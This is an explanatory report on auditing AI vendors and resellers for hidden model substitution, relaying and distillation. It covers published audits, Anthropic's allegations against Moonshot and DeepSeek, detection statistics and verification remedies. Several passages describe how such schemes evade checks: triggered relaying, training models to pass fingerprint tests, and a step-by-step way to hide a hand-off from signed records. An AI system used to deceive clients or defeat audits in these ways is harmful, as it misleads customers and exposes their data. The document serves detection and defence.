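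Lin and colleagues also held 25-turn conversations. They told the model that it was a toy expert whose favourite toy was LEGO, changed the favourite to Transformers halfway through, and asked about both at the end. The official GPT-4o answered correctly in all five runs. One gateway's version answered one of the two final questions correctly in only one run and the other in only two. It also returned four different values of an identifying code that usually changes when the system behind a service changes, while the official service returned one. The gateway might have replaced the model or quietly dropped the early part of the conversation.

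Another gateway's version of GPT-4o-mini did better than the official one. It passed both of the last two questions in four of five runs, while the official model passed them in one and two runs, respectively. A stronger model may have been answering, but five runs is a small sample, and the gateway might manage long conversations differently.

The bills matched the published prices at eight of the ten gateways. The other two overcharged by 7.6% and 62.8%, and at the worse one, conversations that should have cost $6.81 cost $11.09. This check uses the gateways' own token counts, so it would miss inflated counts. One gateway reported about 365,000 output tokens for conversations that took about 201,000 on the official service, but it passed because its bill agreed with its count. It may have inflated the count, or its answers may have been longer.

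One gateway's response times varied much more than the official service's. The earlier manuscript said this "indicates" that the gateway may switch between models. In the published paper, Lin and colleagues interpreted the same measurements more cautiously, adding server load and network conditions as possible causes. They had no access to any gateway's routing records, and they conceal the gateways' names, so customers can't easily check the results.

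### Claude at a discount

Fang and colleagues used Knowledge-Boundary Fingerprinting, their test based on obscure facts, to audit 42 endpoints on 11 reseller platforms. It flagged 12 of them. Ten of the 12 were sold as Claude models, the most expensive on the list. The test flagged Claude Opus 4.6 on seven of the ten platforms that sold it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on three of 11. The other two flagged endpoints were sold as GLM-4.7. The test flagged no endpoints sold as GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 or Gemini 3 Flash.

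A false-positive rate of 5% would produce about two false alarms among 42 honest endpoints, so chance alone is unlikely to explain 12. But the evidence is much stronger for some endpoints than for others. Fang and colleagues give detailed results for 28 endpoints on six platforms, and seven of those endpoints failed. On one platform, the Opus endpoint's answers differed from the stored Opus answers 47.9% of the time and the Sonnet endpoint's differed from the stored Sonnet answers 43.8% of the time, compared with 4.3% and 1.3% for the reference endpoints. Those rates are in the range expected from an entirely different model. Two of the other flagged endpoints had mismatch rates of 8.2% and 9.0%, close to the threshold. Fang and colleagues repeated the test three times for the Claude endpoints on the two worst platforms and tested the others only once.

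They also found a useful comparison within platforms. Seven platforms sold the same Claude models at a lower and a higher price:

| Model | Platforms flagged at the lower price | Platforms flagged at the higher price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

On average, about 16% of answers disagreed with the reference at the lower price, compared with 5% to 8% at the higher price. A platform's location, software and general competence are presumably similar at both prices, so they can't easily explain the difference. This comparison suggests that price matters, and it is stronger evidence than the regression in the shadow-API audit, which suggests that price doesn't matter.

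Fang and colleagues still do not know what any platform was running. They treat a flag as a reason to investigate and say that establishing its cause would take further independent evidence.

### Moonshot and the requests for Kimi

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, had silently forwarded customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's. In one ten-day period, Moonshot reportedly relayed almost 300,000 customer requests, the vast majority to Claude Opus. Anthropic does not allow access to its models from China, and it says the requests came through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. If Moonshot spread the requests evenly, each account sent fewer than six a day, and its traffic would look much like an ordinary customer's.

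Anthropic alleges that Moonshot also saved at least some of the exchanges to train its own models. Training one model on another's answers, called distillation, is common and often legitimate, but Anthropic forbids outside companies from using Claude this way.

According to Anthropic, the relayed requests included sensitive material from two users who believed they were using Kimi. One, an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company, had entered internal code and working login details from several companies. The other, whom Anthropic considers likely to have links to the Chinese military, had loaded surveillance-camera data and asked whether a particular person was behaving abnormally.

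If the account is accurate, it supports all four claims: the service differed from what Moonshot declared, Claude wrote the answers, customers' data left Moonshot, and Anthropic received it. Anthropic says it doesn't know whether Moonshot had told its customers about the relaying, so even the supplier can't be certain from its own records that it was undisclosed.

### DeepSeek, Xiaomi and the larger totals

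Anthropic makes a similar allegation against DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, but describes a more selective method. DeepSeek reportedly checked incoming requests for text showing they came from certain coding harnesses, such as Claude Code, the Claude Agent SDK or OpenCode. It tagged those users and relayed selected users' requests to Claude Opus. Anthropic says the relayed material included a technology company's internal plans and working login details for a Russian government database.

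Anthropic says that Xiaomi, by contrast, saved conversations between customers and its own MiMo models, then replayed them through Claude to produce training data. Anthropic found no indication that Xiaomi showed Claude's answers to its customers. MiMo apparently did the work as advertised, so the first two claims would be false. The third and fourth would still be true because customers' conversations reached another company, which no test of MiMo's answers could have revealed.

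Anthropic also gives a total for all the exchanges that it attributes to each company's distillation campaign. These totals are not counts of relayed customer requests:

| Company | Customer requests relayed and answered by Claude | All exchanges attributed to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Almost 300,000 in ten days | Over 23 million, May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | No figure given | Over 12.1 million in 14 days, July 2026 |
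| Xiaomi | None reported | Over 400,000 in 20 days, March and April 2026 |

The news article *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI Over Anthropic's Claims They Route Requests* (Dellinger, 2026) confuses these figures by describing both the 23 million and the 12.1 million as user inputs that the companies sent to Claude. Anthropic doesn't say how many of these exchanges began with a customer. It says Moonshot also harvested material by other means, so dividing one figure by the other wouldn't give a meaningful share.

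### How much weight Anthropic's account can bear

Anthropic competes with all three companies. It was preparing to go public when it made the allegations, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. It has an interest in persuading customers that cheaper rivals are copying its work and mishandling their data. The evidence is in private logs. Anthropic's report lists web addresses that outsiders can investigate for some of the cyberattacks and scams it describes, but nothing comparable for the relaying.

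Anthropic's logs would be good evidence that someone sent it a conversation addressed to Kimi, because Anthropic can read the text that arrives on its servers. They would be weaker evidence of who sent it. Anthropic says it attributes the campaigns with high confidence, but it also reports that some accounts in a network used by Alibaba carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an account's place in that network doesn't show which company was using it.

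Customers received their answers from Moonshot, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it knows that these were Claude's answers. It could have inferred this from its logs, because chat services usually send the whole conversation to the model with each new message. If a request contained Claude's earlier answer followed by a customer's reaction to it, the customer must have seen that answer. Anthropic refused to make the same accusation against Xiaomi, which suggests that it had some way of telling the two situations apart.

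The claim that DeepSeek tagged users is the hardest to explain from logs alone. Anthropic could notice that the relayed requests all came from a few harnesses, but the tagging would have happened inside DeepSeek's systems. An engineer might have shown Claude the relevant code when asking for help with it, but Anthropic doesn't say so.

Anthropic's account is more credible because it names the companies and gives dates, methods and numbers that they could dispute from their own records. None had disputed them in the first reports. According to NDTV Profit, Moonshot declined to comment, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to a request made outside business hours, but such silence is only weak evidence for the account. China's Commerce Ministry had recently said that accusations of industrial-scale distillation had "no factual or legal basis", but this general reply did not address whether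 companies had relayed their customers' requests.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, began its own inquiry. Dellinger, citing a report by The Information, wrote on 22 September that the regulator had questioned executives from several Chinese AI companies and then focused on DeepSeek and Moonshot. The inquiry alone doesn't establish wrongdoing, and it came just before a summit between the Chinese and US presidents at which AI was on the agenda. But the regulator could presumably demand the companies' records, which would be the best independent check on Anthropic's account.

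For now, it seems likely that customers' text reached Claude through Moonshot and DeepSeek, because Anthropic could observe this directly and the examples are specific. Accepting Anthropic's claims about the number of requests and the companies' internal methods requires much more trust in Anthropic.

### Why a client might not have noticed

Anthropic presents the relaying as its own discovery and mentions no customer or outside auditor who noticed it first. Customers had little reason to complain, since they would have been getting answers from a more expensive model.

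The resale audits look mainly for the opposite, a cheap model sold as an expensive one. List prices would also have been misleading. In March 2026, Fang and colleagues recorded prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with $0.40 and $2.50 for a Kimi K2 model. A client comparing these prices would have concluded that Moonshot couldn't afford to relay anything to Opus. But Anthropic says the proxy services behind such networks use stolen cards and access keys, so the list price may have had little to do with what Moonshot paid. Moonshot may also have been willing to pay for training data.

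The number of tests a client would have needed depends on the share of requests that Moonshot relayed, which nobody has published. If Kimi handled three million requests a day, 30,000 relayed requests would be 1% of them, and a client might need about 1,000 requests to see even one sign of Claude.

That calculation assumes random relaying, but DeepSeek's relaying was reportedly not random. To trigger it, an auditor would have needed to send questions from inside one of the coding harnesses, using an account that DeepSeek had selected. Questions sent straight to DeepSeek's API would not have triggered it, however many the auditor asked.

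These cases also cast doubt on using the developer's own service as the reference endpoint, which is the usual choice. If the developer relays requests to another model, the tester may store that model's answers as the genuine model's fingerprint. A researcher who recorded reference answers from DeepSeek's official service through OpenCode during the relaying might have recorded Claude's answers instead.

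Moonshot and DeepSeek publish the weights of many of their models, so an auditor could run a local copy of the advertised model and compare it with the company's service. If a reply from Moonshot's Kimi sounds like Claude, the cause could be relaying or training on Claude's answers. If the local copy sounds like Claude too, training is the simpler explanation.

### Cursor's Composer and its Kimi base

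In March 2026, Cursor, which sells a code editor with built-in AI agents, released a model called Composer 2 and presented it as its own. A developer who inspected the software's network traffic soon found an internal model name that pointed to Kimi K2.5, one of Moonshot's open-weight models. Cursor then confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5 and done extensive further training, and a co-founder said the company should have named the base model at launch.

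A fingerprint test might well have correctly traced Cursor's Composer 2 to Moonshot's Kimi, but it would not have shown where the model was running, because an open-weight model can run anywhere. Moonshot said that Cursor was using Kimi through Fireworks AI, a US company that hosts models, under a commercial agreement. From the test result alone, a client could easily have concluded instead that Cursor was sending the client's code to Moonshot.

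The leaked name was better evidence than a fingerprint because it came from Cursor's own systems, and Cursor's confirmation established the model's origin. Neither the name nor the confirmation showed that Moonshot had received customers' code. A client worried about confidentiality would have done better to ask about Fireworks and check whether Cursor had already named it as a supplier.

### People sold as software, and software sold as people

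Nate was a shopping app that promised to complete purchases automatically on almost any website. In April 2025, US prosecutors charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with defrauding investors who had put more than $40 million into the company. They alleged that the app's real automation rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors in a call centre in the Philippines had completed the purchases by hand. The charges concern what Saniger told investors rather than shoppers.

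A shopper would have seen a completed order whether software or a contractor had placed it, and a model-identification test would not have helped because there was hardly any model to identify. The evidence that exposed the arrangement came from inside the business. The Information had reported in 2022 that people handled a large share of the transactions, and the prosecutors' case rests on the gap between Saniger's claims and the company's actual automation rate. If the allegations are true, the first claim holds. The third depends on whether the contractors count as part of Nate's organisation.

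The Anthropic report that describes the relaying cases also describes the reverse arrangement. A Chinese app studio advertised its dating apps as fully human but used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks in April 2026. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to take live video calls and follow users on social media.

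A suspicious user would naturally try those checks. A user who asked for a video call could get one with a real person, even though Claude had written most of the messages on the app. The studio's software also tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a machine. Even Anthropic could not detect the deception from any single conversation, because the studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app.

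## False accusations and missed cases

A test that is rarely wrong about honest vendors can still be wrong about half the vendors it flags. Suppose a consultancy tests 1,000 contract-review vendors, of which 50 secretly sub-delegate. The test catches 45 of those 50 (90%) and wrongly flags about 48 of the 950 honest vendors (5%), so only 49% of the flagged vendors are guilty. If the false-positive rate were 1%, the test would wrongly flag about ten honest vendors, and 83% of the flagged vendors would be guilty.

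The answer depends heavily on the base rate. The table assumes 90% detection throughout.

| Base rate | Flagged vendors that are guilty, 5% false-positive rate | Flagged vendors that are guilty, 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 48% |
| 5% | 49% | 83% |
| 20% | 82% | 96% |
| 50% | 95% | 99% |

Repeated testing increases the number of false accusations. A marketplace that tests 200 honest vendors every month at a 1% false-positive rate should expect 24 false alarms a year. If the errors are independent, each vendor has an 11% chance of being flagged at least once in that year. A second test would clear most of the flagged vendors, but not one whose unusual harness caused the flag, because the harness will still be there.

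No representative base rate for undisclosed sub-delegation is known. The live audits mostly tested resellers that researchers already had reason to suspect, and they counted flags, not confirmed cases. If the test's error rates are known, a tester can correct for them:

base rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate).

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found in their shadow-API audit that 45.8% of the endpoints failed the fingerprint test. With the error rates they measured (3% false positives and 95% detection), the formula gives a base rate of 47%. With the 31% false-positive rate that Fang and colleagues found for the same tool, it gives 23%. Both figures are for model substitution at three resellers, so neither is a good estimate of the base rate among agent vendors.

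### Innocent causes of a flag

Several ordinary practices can make an honest vendor look guilty.

| Cause | What the client may notice | What would help to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-hosted open weights | Answers match another company's model, as with Cursor and Kimi | Evidence of where the model runs |
| Distillation | Answers and habits resemble a rival's | Whether the vendor agent changes when the rival updates its model |
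| Shared training data | Two models make the same odd mistakes | Whether unrelated models make them too |
| Quantisation | Answers differ slightly from the reference | A comparison with a quantised local copy |
| Updates | Answers change from one month to the next | The vendor's release notes |
| Caching (storing answers for reuse) | Repeated questions get fast, identical answers | Whether rewording the question brings back the variation |
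| In-house routing | Behaviour changes between tasks | The vendor's account of its own models |

Caching can cause even a simple test to falsely accuse an honest service. In the earlier example, the reference endpoint answered "high" 80% of the time when asked about a clause's risk. Suppose an honest service runs the same model but stores its first answer, "high", and repeats it. The maximum mean discrepancy is then 0.68 + 1 − 2 × 0.80 = 0.08 instead of 0, a difference the test would detect with a large enough sample.

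Differences in how companies run the same model are also common. Zhang and colleagues used a test that asks for random digits to compare 15 pairs of providers selling the same model, and flagged 14 of the pairs. They attribute the flags to quantisation and differences in the low-level code that runs on the processors. A client who took each flag as evidence of relaying could have made 14 false accusations.

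Making a test more tolerant may cause it to miss real cases. *API-TAIL* first fits a single temperature to the whole batch of answers, which absorbs most of the effect of a provider's settings, then counts the answers that still look odd. On 26 real endpoints that appeared honest, its false-positive rate never exceeded 6.9%. The researchers also adapted Model Equality Testing and the rank-based uniformity test to tolerate the same range of settings. Both then raised almost no false alarms, but they detected nothing in the main trials, where 10% of 200 answers came from a substitute. The company behind *API-TAIL* ran these comparisons, so an independent repetition would be useful.

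### Models trained on a rival's answers

Distillation is the most troublesome innocent explanation, because it can make a vendor's output closely match a particular rival's even when the vendor delegates no work. The distilled model (the student) runs on the vendor's machines but writes somewhat like the rival's model (its teacher).

*Who Taught You That?* (2025) tests whether a student model's answers reveal which of several candidate models taught it. It finds a fairly strong signal in recurring sequences of parts of speech, which reflect sentence structure more than subject matter.

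A vendor will often train a student further before selling it, which might remove the signal. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, tested this with a method that uses only text:

1. Replace each word in the answers with its part of speech, and count every sequence of three to five. "Let me try" becomes verb, pronoun, verb, part of a pattern typical of one Qwen model.
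2. Average the counts for each candidate teacher, and drop the patterns that all the candidates use about equally.
3. Measure the distance between the student's answers and each candidate's average.
4. Subtract the distance expected of an unrelated model, estimated from the other candidates, and divide by the usual spread. The candidate with the lowest score is the likeliest teacher.

They tested the method on two small models that DeepSeek had trained on answers from its larger model R1, and on 12 public models that other groups had trained further from those two. For ten of the 12, the further training included no R1 answers. The method identified R1 as the teacher of all 14 models on each of four sets of questions. It did not identify R1 as the teacher of the two original models, before DeepSeek trained them on R1's answers. The method from *Who Taught You That?* identified R1 for nine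 of the 12 on mathematical questions, but for only one on conversational questions.

A model trained on other models' answers can also pick up the style of more than one of them. Jang and colleagues examined a model whose training data included answers from both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found that the training had moved its style towards both. If the contract-review agent resembles two rivals, the vendor may be running a single in-house model trained on answers from both, without relaying requests to either.

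A model trained on records of an agent's work can pick up the agent's habits. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compared a coding model with its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between their actions was 0.25, versus 0.52 between different generations of one model family and 0.53 for one model in two harnesses. The student and teacher also shared their most distinctive habit, running a test immediately after creating a file. This is only one student–teacher pair, so other students may inherit less.

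A match in both style and actions is therefore consistent with both relaying and distillation. Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of both, so a Claude-like answer from either company is ambiguous. Anthropic also attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and says Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but it doesn't accuse Alibaba of answering its customers with Claude. If Anthropic's account is right, a Claude-like answer from Qwen would probably come from training.

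The best way to tell relaying from distillation may be to wait for the rival to update its model. If the vendor relays to the rival's latest model, its answers will change the same day, while a distilled model won't change until the vendor retrains it. The manufacturer could save answers from both services beforehand and see whether they change together. If they do, relaying is much more likely. If they don't, the vendor may still be relaying to an older version that the rival still offers.

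Failing to find a teacher is also weak evidence that none was used. Jang and colleagues conclude that "non-detection does not establish non-use". They report that further training can hide an earlier teacher, and that adding close relatives of the teacher to the candidate list makes exact identification much harder.

### Why tests miss real cases

Relaying is harder to detect when it is rare, because a test includes fewer relayed answers. If a vendor relays 5% of requests, a test of 200 requests will include about ten. *API-TAIL*'s detection rate at this level ranged from 0% to 96% across 16 combinations of substitute model and test conditions, with a median of 55%. When 10% of requests were relayed, the median was 99%, but the detection rate for one substitute was still 0%.

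Triggered relaying can be even harder to detect. If none of the test requests meets the vendor's rule for relaying, as could easily have happened with DeepSeek, the detection rate is no better than the false-positive rate.

If the sub-delegate uses the same model and settings as the vendor, the total variation distance is close to 0 and tests of the answers are almost useless, though a canary might still work.

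Rewriting a relayed answer can remove the fingerprint of the model that produced it. Light reformatting may not be enough, since Jang and colleagues found that stripping out markup changed a model's fingerprint without erasing it. They left thorough rewriting for future work.

Finally, a vendor may recognise the test, as in the benchmark evasion that Cai and colleagues describe. Zhang and colleagues cite work showing that a developer can train a weaker model to pass fingerprint tests. Vendors with the most to hide have the strongest reason to evade detection, so tests probably catch them less often than they catch unsuspecting services in experiments.

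How much a pass should reassure the client depends on how often the test misses guilty vendors and accuses innocent ones. Suppose 5% of vendors are guilty, and the test catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the innocent ones. A vendor that passes then has only a 0.6% chance of being guilty. If guilty vendors relay work so rarely that the test catches just 6% of them, the chance stays at about 5%, and the client has learned almost nothing.

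### Combining several pieces of evidence

A client with several weak clues can combine them using *likelihood ratios*. A clue's likelihood ratio is its probability if the vendor is relaying, divided by its probability if the vendor is honest. Multiplying the initial odds of relaying by this ratio gives the new odds. For the test with 90% detection and 5% false positives, a flag has a ratio of 0.90/0.05 = 18. With a 5% base rate, the flag raises the odds from 1 to 19 to 18 to 19, a probability of about 49%.

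The client can multiply the likelihood ratios of two clues only if the clues are independent both when the vendor is relaying and when it isn't. Style and error signatures are not independent in this way when both reflect the same model.

Suppose the manufacturer suspects relaying to a rival that keeps its weights private. If the vendor is relaying, style and errors each match the rival's with probability 0.9. One in ten honest vendors has trained its own model on the rival's answers, and for them each match also has probability 0.9. For the other honest vendors, it is 0.02. An honest vendor's style then matches with probability

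0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.108,

which gives a ratio of 0.9/0.108 = 8.3. The ratio for errors is the same, and multiplying the two gives 69. But the probability that both match for an honest vendor is

0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.02² ≈ 0.081,

so the correct ratio is 0.81/0.081 = 10. Starting from a base rate of 5%, the mistaken calculation puts the chance of relaying at 78%, and the correct one at 34%.

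More fingerprint tests wouldn't raise the ratio above 10 in this example, because one honest vendor in ten would match the fingerprint on every test for an innocent reason.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) uses a different method to combine tests of whether a service is running the advertised model. It sends 50 requests for each of five kinds of question and calculates a p-value for each kind, the chance that an honest service would look at least as unusual. It then merges the p-values with the Cauchy combination method, which remains fairly accurate when the tests are related. If all five p-values are 0.01, the combined value is also 0.01, whereas Fisher's method, which assumes independence, would give about one in 700,000. In trials with 16 models and 240 possible substitutions, the combined results clearly separated honest services from complete substitutions on average.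 The Cauchy method prevents a tester from counting one coincidence five times, but it can't rule out distillation, which would affect all five results.

### A combined judgement on the contract-review agent

Suppose the vendor says that it reviews every contract in-house with its own model and uses no outside services. The manufacturer has three pieces of evidence, to which it assigns these rough probabilities:

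| Evidence | If the vendor relays to the rival | If the vendor works in-house | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style and errors both match the rival's model | 0.81 | 0.081 | 10 |
| The vendor copies an unusual price change by the rival within a week | 0.30 | 0.15 | 2 |
| A review quotes a canary rate shown only to a computer on the rival's own network | 0.20 | 0.01 | 20 |

A vendor that relays work would usually produce no canary result, but a canary result is still strong evidence of relaying because an in-house reviewer would very rarely produce one.

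The ratios multiply to 400. With a base rate of 5%, the odds of relaying become 400 to 19, a probability of about 95%. With a base rate of 1%, the probability is 80%. Without the canary, the probability at the 5% base rate would be 51%.

The least certain number is probably the 0.01, the share of in-house vendors that open links with the rival's browsing tool. If one in ten did so, the canary's ratio would fall to 2 and the probability of relaying to 68%. The manufacturer should therefore find out which browsing tool a vendor uses before accusing it. The calculation also treats the canary and the fingerprints as independent, although a vendor that trained on the rival's answers may be more likely to buy the rival's other products.

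The evidence supports the four claims to different degrees:

1. *The service differs from what the vendor declared.* This is very likely, because even a browsing tool would contradict the vendor's statement that it uses no outside services.
2. *The rival's model produced the output.* This is about 95% likely on these assumptions, but mostly because of the canary. The fingerprints alone would give 34%.
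3. *Work or data left the vendor's organisation.* This is nearly certain for the link and about 95% likely for the contract's text.
4. *The rival received it.* The same figures apply, provided that the computer was the rival's own.

The table also compares only two explanations. A third is that the vendor hired another company that relays the contracts to the rival, in which case both companies have received them.

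### What signed delegation records add

Signed records could replace some of this guesswork when vendors cooperate. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) proposes a system in which every company that runs agents has a secret signing key. When a company releases an answer, its software signs a hash, a short code calculated from the exact text. When its agent delegates to another company's agent, both companies sign a record of the hand-off. Each record also includes its position in the delegation chain.

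The client checks the signatures, compares the hash with the answer it received, and confirms that the number of records matches the stated depth. If the vendor discloses a sub-delegate, the client can later prove which company released a text and that both companies agreed to the hand-off. Because both companies must sign, someone who steals the sub-delegate's key can't forge a link to the vendor, as they could in simpler designs where only the sub-delegate signs.

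Liu and Yu's software rejected all 27,000 altered or malformed chains they tested. In a live test with a small model, the co-signed records increased the average task time from 771 to 813 milliseconds. The researchers simulated all the companies in these experiments on their own machines.

Now suppose the contract-review vendor wants to hide a hand-off to the rival:

1. The vendor agent sends the contract through an ordinary customer account at the rival, and the vendor's software creates no delegation record.
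2. The rival returns a redraft, and the vendor signs it. The signature is valid and the hash matches, because the vendor really did release this text.
3. The vendor presents a chain containing only its own record. The stated depth matches the number of records.
4. No record mentions a second company, so the client has no reason to look for a second signature.

If nobody records a hand-off, every check in Liu and Yu's system still passes. The depth check can detect only that someone has removed a record from a longer chain. Liu and Yu rely on each company's own software to issue the records, and they exclude compromised software from the threats they consider. Their system therefore provides good evidence about the hand-offs a vendor admits to, but it can't show that there were no others.

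The rival's records might reveal the missing hand-off. If the rival also signs a hash of every answer, the manufacturer could send the rival a hash of the redraft and ask whether it matches one on record. This would fail if the vendor had changed even a comma. The rival could instead refuse any work that arrives without a delegation record, but a general model service can't easily tell whether a customer is sending its own contract or someone else's.

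The vendor's signature would still have some value as evidence. If a canary or a supplier's logs later exposed the hand-off, the manufacturer would have a signed chain that left it out.

### Remedies that do not rely on inference

A client can also ask for direct evidence of how the vendor works:

| Remedy | What it can establish | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Audit rights | Potentially all four claims, from network logs, invoices and supplier contracts | The vendor keeps the logs and may omit some |
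| Hardware attestation | Which code and model ran on a sealed processor | The client must trust the chip's manufacturer |
| Verifiable computation | Whether the declared model produced an answer | It doesn't show who owned the machine or received a copy |
| Running the agent on the client's own systems | That no contract left, if the client blocks outgoing connections | The vendor must hand over its software and model |

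When a contract involves personal data, Article 28 of the GDPR already requires the processor to let the controller audit and inspect it. The manufacturer would have to negotiate this right in its other contracts. An auditor should compare several kinds of record, because a vendor that deletes its network logs may still have a large bill from the rival that it can't explain.

Attesting only the model isn't enough to protect confidentiality, because the vendor's ordinary software could copy the contract before the sealed processor receives it. The manufacturer would need to encrypt each contract so that only the sealed processor could read it, and check that the attested code sends nothing elsewhere. The manufacturer could then largely rule out the third claim, unless the hardware had a flaw.

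Verifiable computation requires a provider to produce evidence that it carried out a calculation as promised. Cai and colleagues discuss zero-knowledge proofs, which provide this evidence without revealing the model's weights, but they note that these proofs require substantial extra computation for large models.

*IMMACULATE* (2026) attempts a more practical version. With its threshold set to flag fewer than one honest request in 100,000, it detected more than 40% of requests answered by a different model and at least 1.3% of those answered by a quantised one. If a vendor substituted 1% of its answers, checking about 750 requests would give a 95% chance of catching it, with less than a 1% chance of flagging an honest vendor. However, the false-positive rate is extrapolated from a few thousand requests.

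Running the agent on the manufacturer's own systems is the most direct way to protect confidentiality, because the manufacturer controls the network and can see any attempt to send a contract out. But the agent would lose access to outside search and translation tools, and a vendor that considers its model a trade secret may refuse.
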